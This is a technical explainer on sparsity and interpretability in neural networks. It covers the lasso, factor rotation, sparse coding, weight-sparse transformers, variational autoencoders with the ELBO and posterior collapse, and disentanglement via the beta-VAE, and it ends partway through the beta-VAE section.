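# Sparsity constraints and the interpretability of deep networks: what a few factors reveal and what stays hidden

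## What does sparsity mean in a neural network, and why might it help us understand one?

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. Training sets the adjustable numbers from examples, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the network gives a particular output.

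Sparsity constraints make most of some set of numbers in a network exactly zero. People also use the term more loosely for constraints that leave only a few numbers in some part of the network to begin with. Engineers mostly want sparsity because zeros take little memory or computation. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), which drew on more than 300 papers, estimates that sparsity could make a model 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy. This report concerns a different hope, that a network with fewer working parts is easier for a person to understand.

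### A network that redraws squares

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. What comes out is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and each layer reads the activations of the layer before it, so a two-layer network computes

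$$f(x)=\sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big),$$

where $x$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. Training measures the network's error on some examples (the loss), nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

Imagine a collection of black images, 64 pixels on a side, each with one white square. The squares differ only in horizontal position, vertical position, size and angle. Each image is 4,096 numbers, but four numbers would be enough to redraw it. The four properties that somebody varied to make the images are called the generative factors.

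An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow passage. Suppose its first half, the encoder, takes the 4,096 pixels to a layer of 256 units and those to a layer of just four. The second half, the decoder, runs the other way, from four numbers back to 4,096. The four-unit layer is the bottleneck, and its activations are latent variables, so called because they appear nowhere in the data. If the decoder can redraw any square from them, then between them they must carry its position, size and angle. ("Between them" matters. Nothing so far gives each property a latent variable of its own.)

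The encoder's first layer has 4,096 × 256 = 1,048,576 weights and its second has 1,024. The encoder therefore uses more than a million weights to summarise an image in four numbers.

### Counting zeros, and getting them

Two measures come up again and again. For a list of numbers $v=(v_1,\dots,v_n)$,

$$\|v\|_0=\text{the number of entries with } v_i\neq 0,\qquad \|v\|_1=\sum_{i=1}^{n}|v_i|.$$

Sparsity is measured by the L0 count, which is the number of non-zero entries. This count is hard to train on because moving a weight from 0.4 to 0.3 doesn't change it, so it provides no direction for training by small adjustments. Testing every possible set of non-zero entries is impractical once there are more than a few dozen entries. The L1 norm does change with small adjustments, and penalizing it also produces exact zeros.

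Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, explained why, for the problem of predicting one quantity from a weighted sum of others. In the simplest case, where the predictors do not overlap, the L1 penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same fixed amount and stops at zero. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients, the older method known as ridge regression, instead multiplies them all by the same fraction. A hard limit on the L0 count keeps the largest few and deletes the rest. Here is what each does to four made-up coefficients:

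| Constraint | Result | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −0.4, 0.2, −1) | 4 | 4.6 |
| L1 penalty, here a shift of 0.5 | (2.5, 0, 0, −0.5) | 2 | 3.0 |
| Hard limit of two non-zero entries | (3, 0, 0, −1) | 2 | 4.0 |
| Squared penalty, here a halving | (1.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.5) | 4 | 2.3 |

The squared penalty gives the smallest L1 norm in the table but no zeros, so a small L1 norm doesn't prove sparsity. The L1 penalty can produce zeros because its pull stays constant as a coefficient shrinks, whereas the pull of a squared penalty fades. However, the L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain nonzero (3 has become 2.5). A hard limit doesn't change the coefficients it keeps, but it must either keep or remove each one entirely, and Tibshirani warns that small changes in the data can then select a very different model.

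### Four constraints under one name

The bottleneck in the squares example limits the number of latent variables to the number of units in the narrowest layer, which the designer chooses. Strictly speaking, this is low dimensionality rather than sparsity, because all four latent variables are normally non-zero for every image. The variational autoencoder (VAE) also penalizes the amount of information that the latent variables carry.

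With sparse activation, by contrast, the layer can be very wide, even wider than the input, but only a few of its units are non-zero for any one input. If the images could show a thousand kinds of shape, a thousand units might each stand for one kind, and a picture of a ring and a letter would switch on two of them. The relevant count is the L0 of the layer's activations for each input. Designers reduce it by adding an L1 penalty on the activations to the loss, or by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the others to zero. A ReLU also produces some zeros on its own. Hoefler and colleagues call this sparsity "ephemeral" because the zeros fall in different places for each input.

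In a sparse mapping, each observed variable depends on only a few latent variables. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, give the examples of film ratings, where a few genres describe each film, and genes, which each take part in a few biological processes. Their model has a selector for every observed variable, which is a list with one entry per latent variable. The model multiplies each latent variable by its entry before the decoder produces the observed variable. If an entry is zero, the observed variable doesn't depend on that latent variable, so the selector's L0 (its number of nonzero entries) is the number of latent variables the observed variable depends on. To get zeros, Moran and colleagues assume in advance that each entry comes either from a distribution concentrated near zero or from a broad one that allows large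 values, and fitting the model to the data determines which.

Their toy case has two factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and seven observed variables, which apart from noise are

$$(z_1,\;2z_1,\;3z_1^2,\;4z_2,\;5z_2,\;6\sin z_2,\;7z_1z_2).$$

Only the last depends on both factors, so 8 of the 14 possible links exist. Moran and colleagues gave the model five latent variables, and training switched off the three unnecessary ones. Both factors are active in every data point here, so a sparse mapping does not imply sparse activation. The constraint also does not suit the squares because, as Moran and colleagues point out, a given pixel, unlike a given gene, has no fixed meaning from one image to the next.

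The weights themselves can also be made sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights. They started with a full network and tightened the limit during training. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The same proportion would leave the squares encoder with roughly 1,050 weights, and each unit in its first layer would take input from about four pixels on average instead of 4,096. It might not still find the square. The zero weights stay in the same places for every input, unlike the zeros in a sparse activation.

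A network can satisfy one of these constraints and none of the others. The squares encoder has a very narrow bottleneck but a million dense weights. Gao and colleagues trained models with extremely sparse weights and a mild limit on activations, which allows one in four to be non-zero. It therefore helps to ask what is sparse when someone claims that a sparse network is interpretable.

### From mental tests to image patches

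Explaining many measurements by a few hidden quantities is much older than neural networks. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that the correlations between schoolboys' marks, in subjects from Classics to music, followed a simple pattern, and he accounted for it with one general factor. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, extended the method to any number of factors. Let $F$ be a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor, whose entries (the loadings) give how far the test draws on the factor. Factor analysis looks for a table such that

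$$R = FF^{\top},$$

where $R$ holds the correlations between the tests, with each test's diagonal entry counting only what it shares with the others. Thurstone thought the result interesting only when the factors were few compared with the tests.

The data alone cannot determine the factor loadings, because rotating the factors changes the loadings but not how well they fit. For example, suppose a vocabulary test has loadings (0.8, 0) on two factors and an arithmetic test has loadings (0, 0.6). Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes these to about (0.57, 0.57) and (−0.42, 0.42). Both sets of loadings imply zero correlation between the tests and account for the same share of each test's variance. The same is true of any rotation $Q$ of a loading matrix $F$, because $(FQ)(FQ)^{\top}=FF^{\top}$.

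Thurstone later proposed choosing the rotation that makes the table sparse, which in this example is the one with a verbal factor and an arithmetical factor. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that this choice is more than a matter of taste. If the true factors are sparse, Varimax, a standard routine for choosing the rotation, can recover them from data. Their argument depends heavily on that condition.

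The lasso, Tibshirani's name for regression with a bound on the L1 norm, brought sparsity to the choice of predictors. Tibshirani wanted sparsity for accuracy and for interpretation, since an analyst with many predictors would often like to know which few have the strongest effects. In one example, he used eight clinical measures to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The lasso kept cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. But when Tibshirani refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data, the range of plausible coefficients included zero for prostate weight, though not for the other two, which shows that a short list of predictors can look more certain than the evidence for it.

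With Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, sparsity moved from the coefficients of a fixed model to the description of each separate input. They wrote an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, small patterns that every image shares, with coefficients $a_i$ that change from image to image. Their method learns the patterns by minimising

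$$\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ penalizes activity spread over many coefficients, $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty, and $\sigma$ here is a scaling constant. They tried $S(x)=|x|$, the L1 penalty, and two smoother functions, and got similar results with all three.

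Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered the patterns. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. Most of the learned functions were short oriented edges at particular places and scales, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Principal components analysis, which looks for directions of greatest variation and has no sparsity term, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain neurons, not to make a machine easier to understand. But the sparsity term had produced parts that a person could recognise, even though the method was given no description of an edge.

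### Why fewer parts might help

People can keep only a few quantities in mind at once, and having only a few also makes experiments practical. With four latent variables and ten settings for each, changing one variable at a time takes 40 pictures, which are enough for a person to see that one variable moves the square sideways and another makes it bigger. Trying every combination would take 10,000 pictures, which is tedious but possible, whereas trying every combination of values for 4,096 pixels is impossible. Sparse weights allow another kind of experiment. If a unit has only four incoming connections, a person can list its inputs and delete each connection in turn to see what changes.

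Researchers in the late 1980s reported that sparser models were easier to interpret, but their models had only tens to hundreds of parameters. How far this applies to large networks was an open question for a long time. Hoefler and colleagues, writing when models already had billions of parameters, said it was still "to be seen" whether sparsity would help much.

There is now some direct evidence. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights from language models and had another model write a short rule for when each weight matters, which they then checked on fresh text. The rule held up for about 10% of the non-zero weights in one sparse model, against 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. For a sparse model from Gao and colleagues the figure was 15%. So sparsity helped a good deal, and most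 of the surviving weights still had no rule that passed. (A rule of this kind also tells a reader when a weight matters, which is less than what it does.)

### What the numbers stand for, and which steps produce them

If sliding one latent variable in the squares network changes only the size of the square, then that variable represents size, at least on images like these. But this doesn't show how the encoder computes size from the pixels. One encoder might add up the white pixels and take the square root of the total. Another might find two neighbouring corners and measure the distance between them. Both give the same answer on clean white squares, so sliding the latent variable can't distinguish them. An image of a square with a hole in the middle can, because the pixel-counting encoder outputs a smaller size and the corner-finding one does not.

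We can ask what a network's internal quantities represent and which steps the network uses to compute them. Answering either question doesn't answer the other. Every multiplication in a network can be inspected, but someone could follow all million of them in the squares encoder without noticing that the result represents a size.

The constraints bear on the two questions differently. A narrow bottleneck and sparse activation are meant to produce quantities that a person can name, but they leave the weights that compute those quantities as dense as before. A sparse mapping shows which latent variables an observed variable depends on, but in the model of Moran and colleagues the selected values still pass through an ordinary neural network, so the form of the dependence stays hidden. Sparse weights are meant to make the steps of the computation understandable, which is why Gao and colleagues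 constrain them. They argue that methods that first find sparse activations and then trace how they interact get readable diagrams by putting complicated and only partly understood computations inside the diagram's parts. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a person needs to know the steps to understand a network, or to understand what it has learned about the world.

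## How does a variational autoencoder reduce data to a few numbers?

A four-unit bottleneck limits how many numbers reach the decoder, but not how much information each number can hold. In principle, one activation could store a square's horizontal position in its first three decimal places and its vertical position in the next three. A variational autoencoder prevents this by adding random noise to each latent variable before the decoder receives it. The noise obscures the fine decimal places, and the training objective penalizes reducing the noise. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced and named the method.

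### Prior, decoder and encoder

It is easiest to start with how the model generates an image. Let $\mathcal N(m,v)$ denote a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Under the prior, which is the distribution of the latent variables before the model has seen any input, each latent variable $z_j$ independently follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$.

The decoder takes a list $z$ of latent values and computes an image $f(z)$. The model doesn't expect real images to match $f(z)$ exactly. It assumes that each pixel scatters around the decoder's output with some variance $s$, so that

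$$p(x\mid z)=\mathcal N\big(f(z),\,s\big)\quad\text{for each pixel.}$$

The number $s$ sets how much mismatch the model treats as noise. To make a new image after training, one draws $z$ from the prior and runs only the decoder.

The encoder maps an image back to the latent variables. For each latent variable it outputs two numbers, a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2(x)$, so an encoder that uses four latent variables for the squares has eight outputs. A mean of 1.2 with a variance of 0.01 places the latent variable at 1.2, give or take about 0.1. Together the outputs define a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ in which the latent variables are independent for any given input. Kingma and Welling chose this independence for simplicity, and the method works without it.

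Why train an encoder at all? Once we have a prior and a decoder, Bayes' rule already fixes which latent values could have produced an image:

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz .$$

The trouble is the integral, which runs over every possible setting of the latent variables and has no formula when the decoder is a neural network. Estimating it by trying random settings doesn't work well either. As Chen (2025), in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models*, explains, settings drawn from the prior rarely land where the decoder would produce anything like the image in question, so the estimate needs a huge number of draws. The encoder is a shortcut that gives an approximate answer for any image in one pass. (It can be wrong, and its errors are a separate problem.)

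### A random draw that training can adjust

During training, the decoder receives a random draw from the encoder's distribution, not the mean. Training requires calculating how the loss would change if the encoder's outputs changed slightly, and there is no obvious way to do this when the loss depends on a random draw.

The solution is the reparameterisation trick. Draw a number $\epsilon_j$ from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, without reference to the input or the weights, and then compute

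$$z_j=\mu_j(x)+\sigma_j(x)\,\epsilon_j .$$

The result has exactly the distribution that the encoder specified, but the randomness now comes only from $\epsilon$, which is drawn separately from the encoder, and the rest is ordinary arithmetic. Take $\mu=1.2$, $\sigma=0.1$ and a draw of $\epsilon=-0.5$, which give $z=1.15$. Raising $\mu$ by 0.01 would raise $z$ by 0.01, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 would lower $z$ by 0.005. Training can therefore trace an error in the decoder's output back through $z$ to the encoder's weights. Kingma and Welling judged an older way of estimating these effects too noisy to be practical. With the trick, they found that one draw per image was enough when they averaged over batches of 100 images.

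### The evidence lower bound

Ideally, training would choose the weights that make the training images as probable as possible, that is, maximise $\log p(x)$. We can't compute $p(x)$, but we can compute something that never exceeds its logarithm. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, derive it in a few lines. For every value of $z$, $p(x)=p(x,z)/p(z\mid x)$. Take logarithms, average over draws from the encoder's distribution $q(z\mid x)$, and multiply and divide by $q$:

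$$\log p(x)=\mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(z\mid x)}{p(z\mid x)}\right].$$

The last average is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the exact answer $p(z\mid x)$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The other average is therefore a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, and its name is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since $p(x,z)=p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$, it splits into two parts that we can work with:

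$$\text{ELBO}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{distance from the prior}} .$$

This KL divergence compares the encoder's distribution with the known prior, and no longer with the unknown exact answer.

With a Gaussian decoder the reconstruction part is just squared error divided by $2s$, apart from a constant. Training a VAE then means minimising

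$$\frac{1}{2s}\,\mathbb E_q\|x-f(z)\|^2+b\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $b=1$ gives the ELBO. The beta-VAE, a variant meant to produce disentangled latent variables, has $b$ above 1.

### What the KL term makes expensive

For a Gaussian encoder and the standard prior, Kingma and Welling work out the KL divergence exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big).$$

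The $\mu_j^2$ term penalizes the encoder for placing an input far from zero, which stops it from spreading inputs so widely that the noise no longer matters. The remaining terms, $\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2$, sum to zero when the variance is 1, and their sum grows without limit as the variance shrinks toward zero. For the earlier example of $\mu=1.2$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, the total is $\tfrac12(1.44+0.01-1+4.61)\approx 2.53$ nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Once the variance is small, each further halving of $\sigma$ adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit. The KL divergence, averaged over the data, is an upper limit on how much information the latent variables carry about the input.

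A latent variable adds nothing to the KL divergence only if its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 for every input. The decoder then receives a random number from the same distribution for every image, so the number carries no information about the image. Any useful latent variable therefore increases the KL divergence, and training keeps it only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that increase.

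### Which directions survive

We can see exactly where this bargain falls by making everything linear. Suppose the data consist of three independent measurements with mean zero and variances 9, 4 and 0.5. Give each measurement a latent variable of its own. The decoder multiplies the latent variable by a weight $w$. The encoder outputs the mean $mx$ and a variance $d$ that doesn't depend on the input. For a measurement of variance $v$, the average loss is

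$$\frac{1}{2s}\Big[v(1-wm)^2+w^2d\Big]+\frac b2\Big[m^2v+d-1-\ln d\Big].$$

The part with $(1-wm)^2$ is the error from reconstructing $x$ at the wrong size, and $w^2d$ is the encoder's noise after it has passed through the decoder. Setting the derivatives with respect to $m$, $d$ and $w$ to zero gives

$$m=\frac{w}{w^2+bs},\qquad d=\frac{bs}{w^2+bs},\qquad w^2=v-bs\ \text{ or }\ w=0 .$$

Since $w^2$ can't be negative, the latent variable can be in use only if $v>bs$. In that case $d=bs/v$, and the KL divergence comes out as

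$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{v}{bs}\ \text{nats.}$$

Otherwise $w=m=0$, $d=1$, and the latent variable is switched off. With the decoder's noise variance at $s=1$, the solutions are:

| KL weight $b$ | Data variance $v$ | Decoder weight $w$ | Encoder weight $m$ | Encoder variance $d$ | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.83 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
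| 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model keeps two directions at $b=1$ and only one at $b=5$. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analysed the case $b=1$ and found that, when the noise variance is fixed, the model can't learn directions with less variance than the noise. They also point out that changing the weight on the KL term has the same effect on training as changing the noise variance, which is why the threshold depends only on the product of $b$ and $s$.

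Suppose the measurement with variance 0.5 kept its latent variable. The encoder scales the measurement to variance 1 and adds noise of variance 0.1, and the decoder undoes the scaling. The reconstruction loss would fall from 0.25 nats to 0.025, but the KL term would rise from 0 to 1.20, so the total loss would increase. For the measurement with variance 9, the same arrangement cuts the reconstruction loss from 4.5 nats to 0.45 with the same rise in the KL term, so the total loss decreases.

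At $b=1$ the model's variance in each direction is $w^2+s$, which can't be less than $s$. If the data have a variance of 0.5 in some direction and $s$ is 1, the model already allows too much spread there, and a latent variable can only add more. Fixing $s$ too high is therefore enough to lose directions. "Don't Blame the ELBO!", by Lucas and colleagues, shows that in the linear case the ELBO has no bad local optima that the exact likelihood lacks, so the KL term doesn't spoil an otherwise sound objective. If training also learns $s$, its best value is the average variance of the directions that the latent variables don't capture, which here would be 0.5 for a model with two latent variables.

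The VAE keeps a direction because of its variance, whatever the measurements are about, so a person has to decide separately whether the direction means anything. Suppose the measurements came from chest X-rays, and the directions with variances 9, 4 and 0.5 were the exposure, the patient's posture and the size of a small nodule. The VAE would keep the exposure and the posture and drop the nodule. If somebody then recorded the nodule's size in units one tenth as large, its variance would be 50, and at $b=1$ and $s=1$ it would get the largest share, about 1.96 nats.

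### An encoder with every step visible

The linear encoder is short enough to write out in full. At $b=1$ and $s=1$ it is

$$\mu_1=0.31\,x_1,\quad \mu_2=0.43\,x_2,\quad \mu_3=0,\qquad \sigma^2=(0.11,\;0.25,\;1).$$

The encoder maps the input $(3,-2,1)$ to the means $(0.94,-0.87,0)$, and from these the decoder reconstructs $(2.67,-1.5,0)$. The first two values have shrunk towards zero, a little like coefficients under the penalties in the previous section, and the third has become zero.

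Measurements are rarely independent like this, but correlated ones don't change much. Take two measurements that each have variance 6.5 and a covariance of 2.5. Their variation is greatest along the direction in which both rise together, where the variance is 9, and it is 4 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The encoder becomes

$$\mu_1=0.22\,(x_1+x_2),\qquad \mu_2=0.31\,(x_1-x_2).$$

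For any number of measurements, let $W$ be the table of decoder weights and $x$ the data with the mean taken off. Then, at $b=1$, Lucas and colleagues give the encoder as

$$\mu=M^{-1}W^\top x,\qquad \text{variances}=\text{diagonal of } sM^{-1},\qquad M=W^\top W+sI ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. They prove that the columns of $W$ at the best solution are the principal components, each stretched by the right amount.

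This result is slightly surprising, given the trouble that rotation caused for Thurstone's factors. Rotating the latent variables still doesn't change the likelihood of the data. But it makes their exact distribution, given an input, correlated, and an encoder with independent noise can't match that, so the ELBO falls. Assuming independent noise therefore picks out one rotation, except among directions with equal variance. The choice depends on variance, not on Thurstone's later preference for a sparse table of loadings.

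Each latent variable in this encoder depends on both measurements, so the weights aren't sparse. We can still follow every step because each latent variable is a single weighted sum. With 4,096 pixels, each sum would have 4,096 weights, which we could still display as a picture. If layers of ReLU units replaced the sums, we could no longer write each latent variable as a single weighted sum. Lucas and colleagues note that the guarantee of a unique best solution fails even for a deep linear encoder, which multiplies several tables of weights together without any non-linearity between them.

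### Unused latent variables in trained networks

The first experiments suggested that non-linear VAEs may switch latent variables off too. Kingma and Welling trained models with more latent variables than the data needed and noticed that the extra ones did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the lower bound.

Asperti (2018) counted them in *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, using networks with 16 latent variables each. He trained the networks on two kinds of 28-by-28-pixel image: handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and black images with one to three white tiles, each 4 pixels square. For each kind of image, he compared a dense network, in which every unit reads the whole previous layer, with a convolutional network, in which a unit reads only a small patch.

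| Images | Network | Unused latent variables, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Dense | 8 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 3 |
| White tiles | Dense | 8 |
| White tiles | Convolutional | 4 |

The unused latent variables were easy to identify. In the dense digit network, the means of one typical active variable had a variance of 0.99 across the images, while the encoder's noise variance for it averaged 0.006. For a typical unused variable, the figures were 0.00007 and 0.985. When Asperti set all the unused variables to zero before generating digits, the pictures looked the same.

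In each case the two figures add up to nearly 1. Asperti derived this condition from the KL term, and in his dense networks the sum averaged 0.997. The linear example meets the condition exactly, because $m^2v+d=1$ for every row of the table above. So at least in this respect, the non-linear networks behave as the simple calculation suggests.

Asperti also watched a latent variable go out of use. He took an active one from the digit network and added noise to it in steps, training the network for one pass through the data after each step. He kept the unused latent variables inactive so that none of them could replace it. At each step he measured how much worse the reconstruction became when he set the variable to zero, and compared that with the variable's KL divergence. At first the network compensated by spreading the means further apart, which raised the KL divergence. Once the variable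 reduced the reconstruction error by less than it added to the KL divergence, its variance jumped towards 1 and its contribution to the reconstruction collapsed. When he removed the noise, the variable became active again after several passes, though it did not necessarily contribute as much as before. When he replaced the KL divergence with a penalty on the square of the latent variables, none fell out of use, which is good evidence that the variance part of the KL term is responsible.

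The number of surviving latent variables depends heavily on the network's architecture, so it does not necessarily equal the number of things that vary in the data. Asperti suggests that, for a given architecture, the data seem to have an intrinsic dimension. In his experiments, the digits needed 8 latent variables in one network and 13 in the other. Seven numbers are enough to describe the tiles (two coordinates for each of up to three tiles, and how many tiles there are), but the convolutional network, which reconstructed the images far better, used 12.

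### Pruning and collapse

Suppose we gave the squares network a fifth latent variable. It would have nothing left to represent, so switching it off would be useful pruning. If the network instead switched off the variable that carried the angle and drew every square upright, it would lose information that was in the data. This loss is usually called posterior collapse, because the encoder's distribution (the approximate posterior) falls back onto the prior. Unfortunately, people also use that name for the useful pruning, and the two cases look identical from the encoder's outputs alone, since the switched-off variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both.

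A variational autoencoder can leave some of its latent variables unused, and researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. Some call it overpruning and try to prevent it. Asperti regards it as a helpful kind of regularisation, and observes that lowering the weight on the KL term brings latent variables back into use but does not necessarily improve the generated images.

Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent variables on MNIST. They counted a latent variable as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. They fixed the noise variance $s$ in one set of runs and learned it from the same starting value in another. Each result is an average over five runs, and a higher ELBO is better.

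| Starting $s$ | Collapsed, $s$ fixed | Collapsed, $s$ learned | ELBO, $s$ learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 73.8% | −1022.2 |
| 1 | 27.4% | 47.9% | −1011.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 29.3% | −1025.4 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.0% | −1030.6 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27.0% | −1038.7 |

With $s$ fixed, the trend matches the linear threshold's prediction. When training learned $s$, the best run left nearly half of its latent variables unused, and the runs that used more had a worse ELBO, so much of the disuse looks like useful pruning. But the runs that started at $s=10$ had many more unused latent variables and also did worse, even though they ended with almost the same noise variance as the best ones (1.32 against 1.18). They seem to have got stuck. That shouldn't happen in the linear model when training learns $s$, so the simple theory fails here.

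The threshold also fails to predict collapse on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. Lucas and colleagues used 500 latent variables and found that 2.5% of them collapsed when $s$ was fixed at 1, compared with 32.7% when it was fixed at 0.1. The threshold would suggest more collapse at the larger $s$.

Kingma and Welling describe in their 2019 introduction how a VAE can get stuck early in training. The decoder is still poor, so the latent variables do little to reduce reconstruction error, but the KL penalty on them applies in full. The easiest way to lower the loss is then to make the encoder match the prior, a state that is hard to leave. One remedy is to start with a weight of zero on the KL term and raise it slowly to 1. Another, known as free bits, removes any advantage in letting a group of latent variables carry less than a minimum amount of information. But Lucas and colleagues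 found that latent variables typically collapsed back to the prior once the KL weight reached 1, and free bits reportedly makes training less stable.

In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that every latent variable collapses when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. This is the threshold at which the last remaining direction collapses in a linear VAE, but they claim it applies to non-linear VAEs too. They tested the rule on 256,000 samples of eight-dimensional Gaussian data whose largest variance was 1, using an encoder and decoder with two hidden layers each. The KL divergence fell to zero as the noise variance reached 1, as the rule predicts. They also report agreement on real images.

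The rule may not hold in general. Li and colleagues derive it from the stability of the collapsed state, but a stable state isn't always the best one. Suppose each image has 1,000 pixels, all black except for one, chosen at random, with a brightness of 10. No direction in these data has a variance above 0.1, so with $s=1$ the rule predicts complete collapse. Yet giving the decoder the lit pixel's position reduces reconstruction error by almost 50 nats, and encoding that position takes only about 7 nats, or somewhat more with Gaussian latent variables. A non-linear VAE would therefore do far better by using its latent variables, if training could reach that solution. The Gaussian test could not have revealed this, because the linear threshold is correct for Gaussian data whatever the decoder. Images of small moving objects resemble the lit-pixel images much more than they resemble Gaussian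 data.

Some theory also supports the opposite hope, that a VAE will keep exactly as many latent variables as it needs. *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* proves that the best possible solutions of a VAE can recover the true dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which they vary. For the squares, that would be four. The linear example makes this plausible, since every direction with any variance passes the threshold once $s$ is small enough. But the proof covers only the best possible solutions, which training may not reach. When Lucas and colleagues trained the same network on the same images, between 23% and 74% of the latent variables ended up unused, depending only on the initial noise variance.

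## Do the learned factors match the factors that generated the data?

A VAE can reconstruct every square perfectly without having a latent variable for size alone. One of its variables might make the square bigger while moving it to the right, and another might make it bigger while moving it to the left. Together they determine the square's size and horizontal position, so the decoder loses no information, but a person who changes either variable sees both properties change.

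Researchers call a representation disentangled when each latent variable tracks one generative factor and stays the same when the others change, and entangled otherwise. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, hoped that disentanglement would make each variable interpretable on its own and let a network apply what it had learned about one factor to new combinations of factors. For example, a network that represents colour and size separately should be able to handle a big green apple after training only on small green and big red ones.

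### Moving one variable at a time

The usual check is a latent traversal. Researchers encode an image and hold every latent variable except one at its mean. They set the remaining variable to a series of values, say from −3 to 3, which covers nearly all of the prior, and decode each setting. They then look along the resulting strip of pictures to see what changes.

Higgins and colleagues made strips like this from CelebA photographs. In their model, the beta-VAE, one variable turned the head from side to side, and others changed the expression or the hair style. In a plain VAE, the variable that turned the head also affected emotion, glasses and gender. When trained on pictures of chairs, the beta-VAE generated an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that none of the training images showed.

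Traversals are better at exposing a failure than at establishing a success. Kim and Mnih (2018) point out in *Disentangling by Factorising* that a fair comparison of two methods would need strips from many starting images and many training runs, all judged by eye. A traversal also runs only the decoder once the encoder has supplied the starting values, so it doesn't show how the encoder calculated them. There was no alternative to traversals for photographs, because a proper measurement needs images whose factors somebody chose, and nobody had recorded the factors behind the photographs.

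### The beta-VAE and dSprites

Higgins and colleagues built such a collection, now usually called dSprites. Each image is 64 pixels on a side and shows one white shape on black. The shape is a heart, an oval or a square, and it comes in 6 sizes, 40 angles, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears once, which makes

$$3\times 6\times 40\times 32\times 32=737{,}280$$

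images, with factors that are independent by construction. One factor is awkward, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an oval after a half turn. The image doesn't always determine the angle that the collection records.

The beta-VAE maximises the evidence lower bound with a heavier weight on the KL term:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),\qquad \beta>1 .$$

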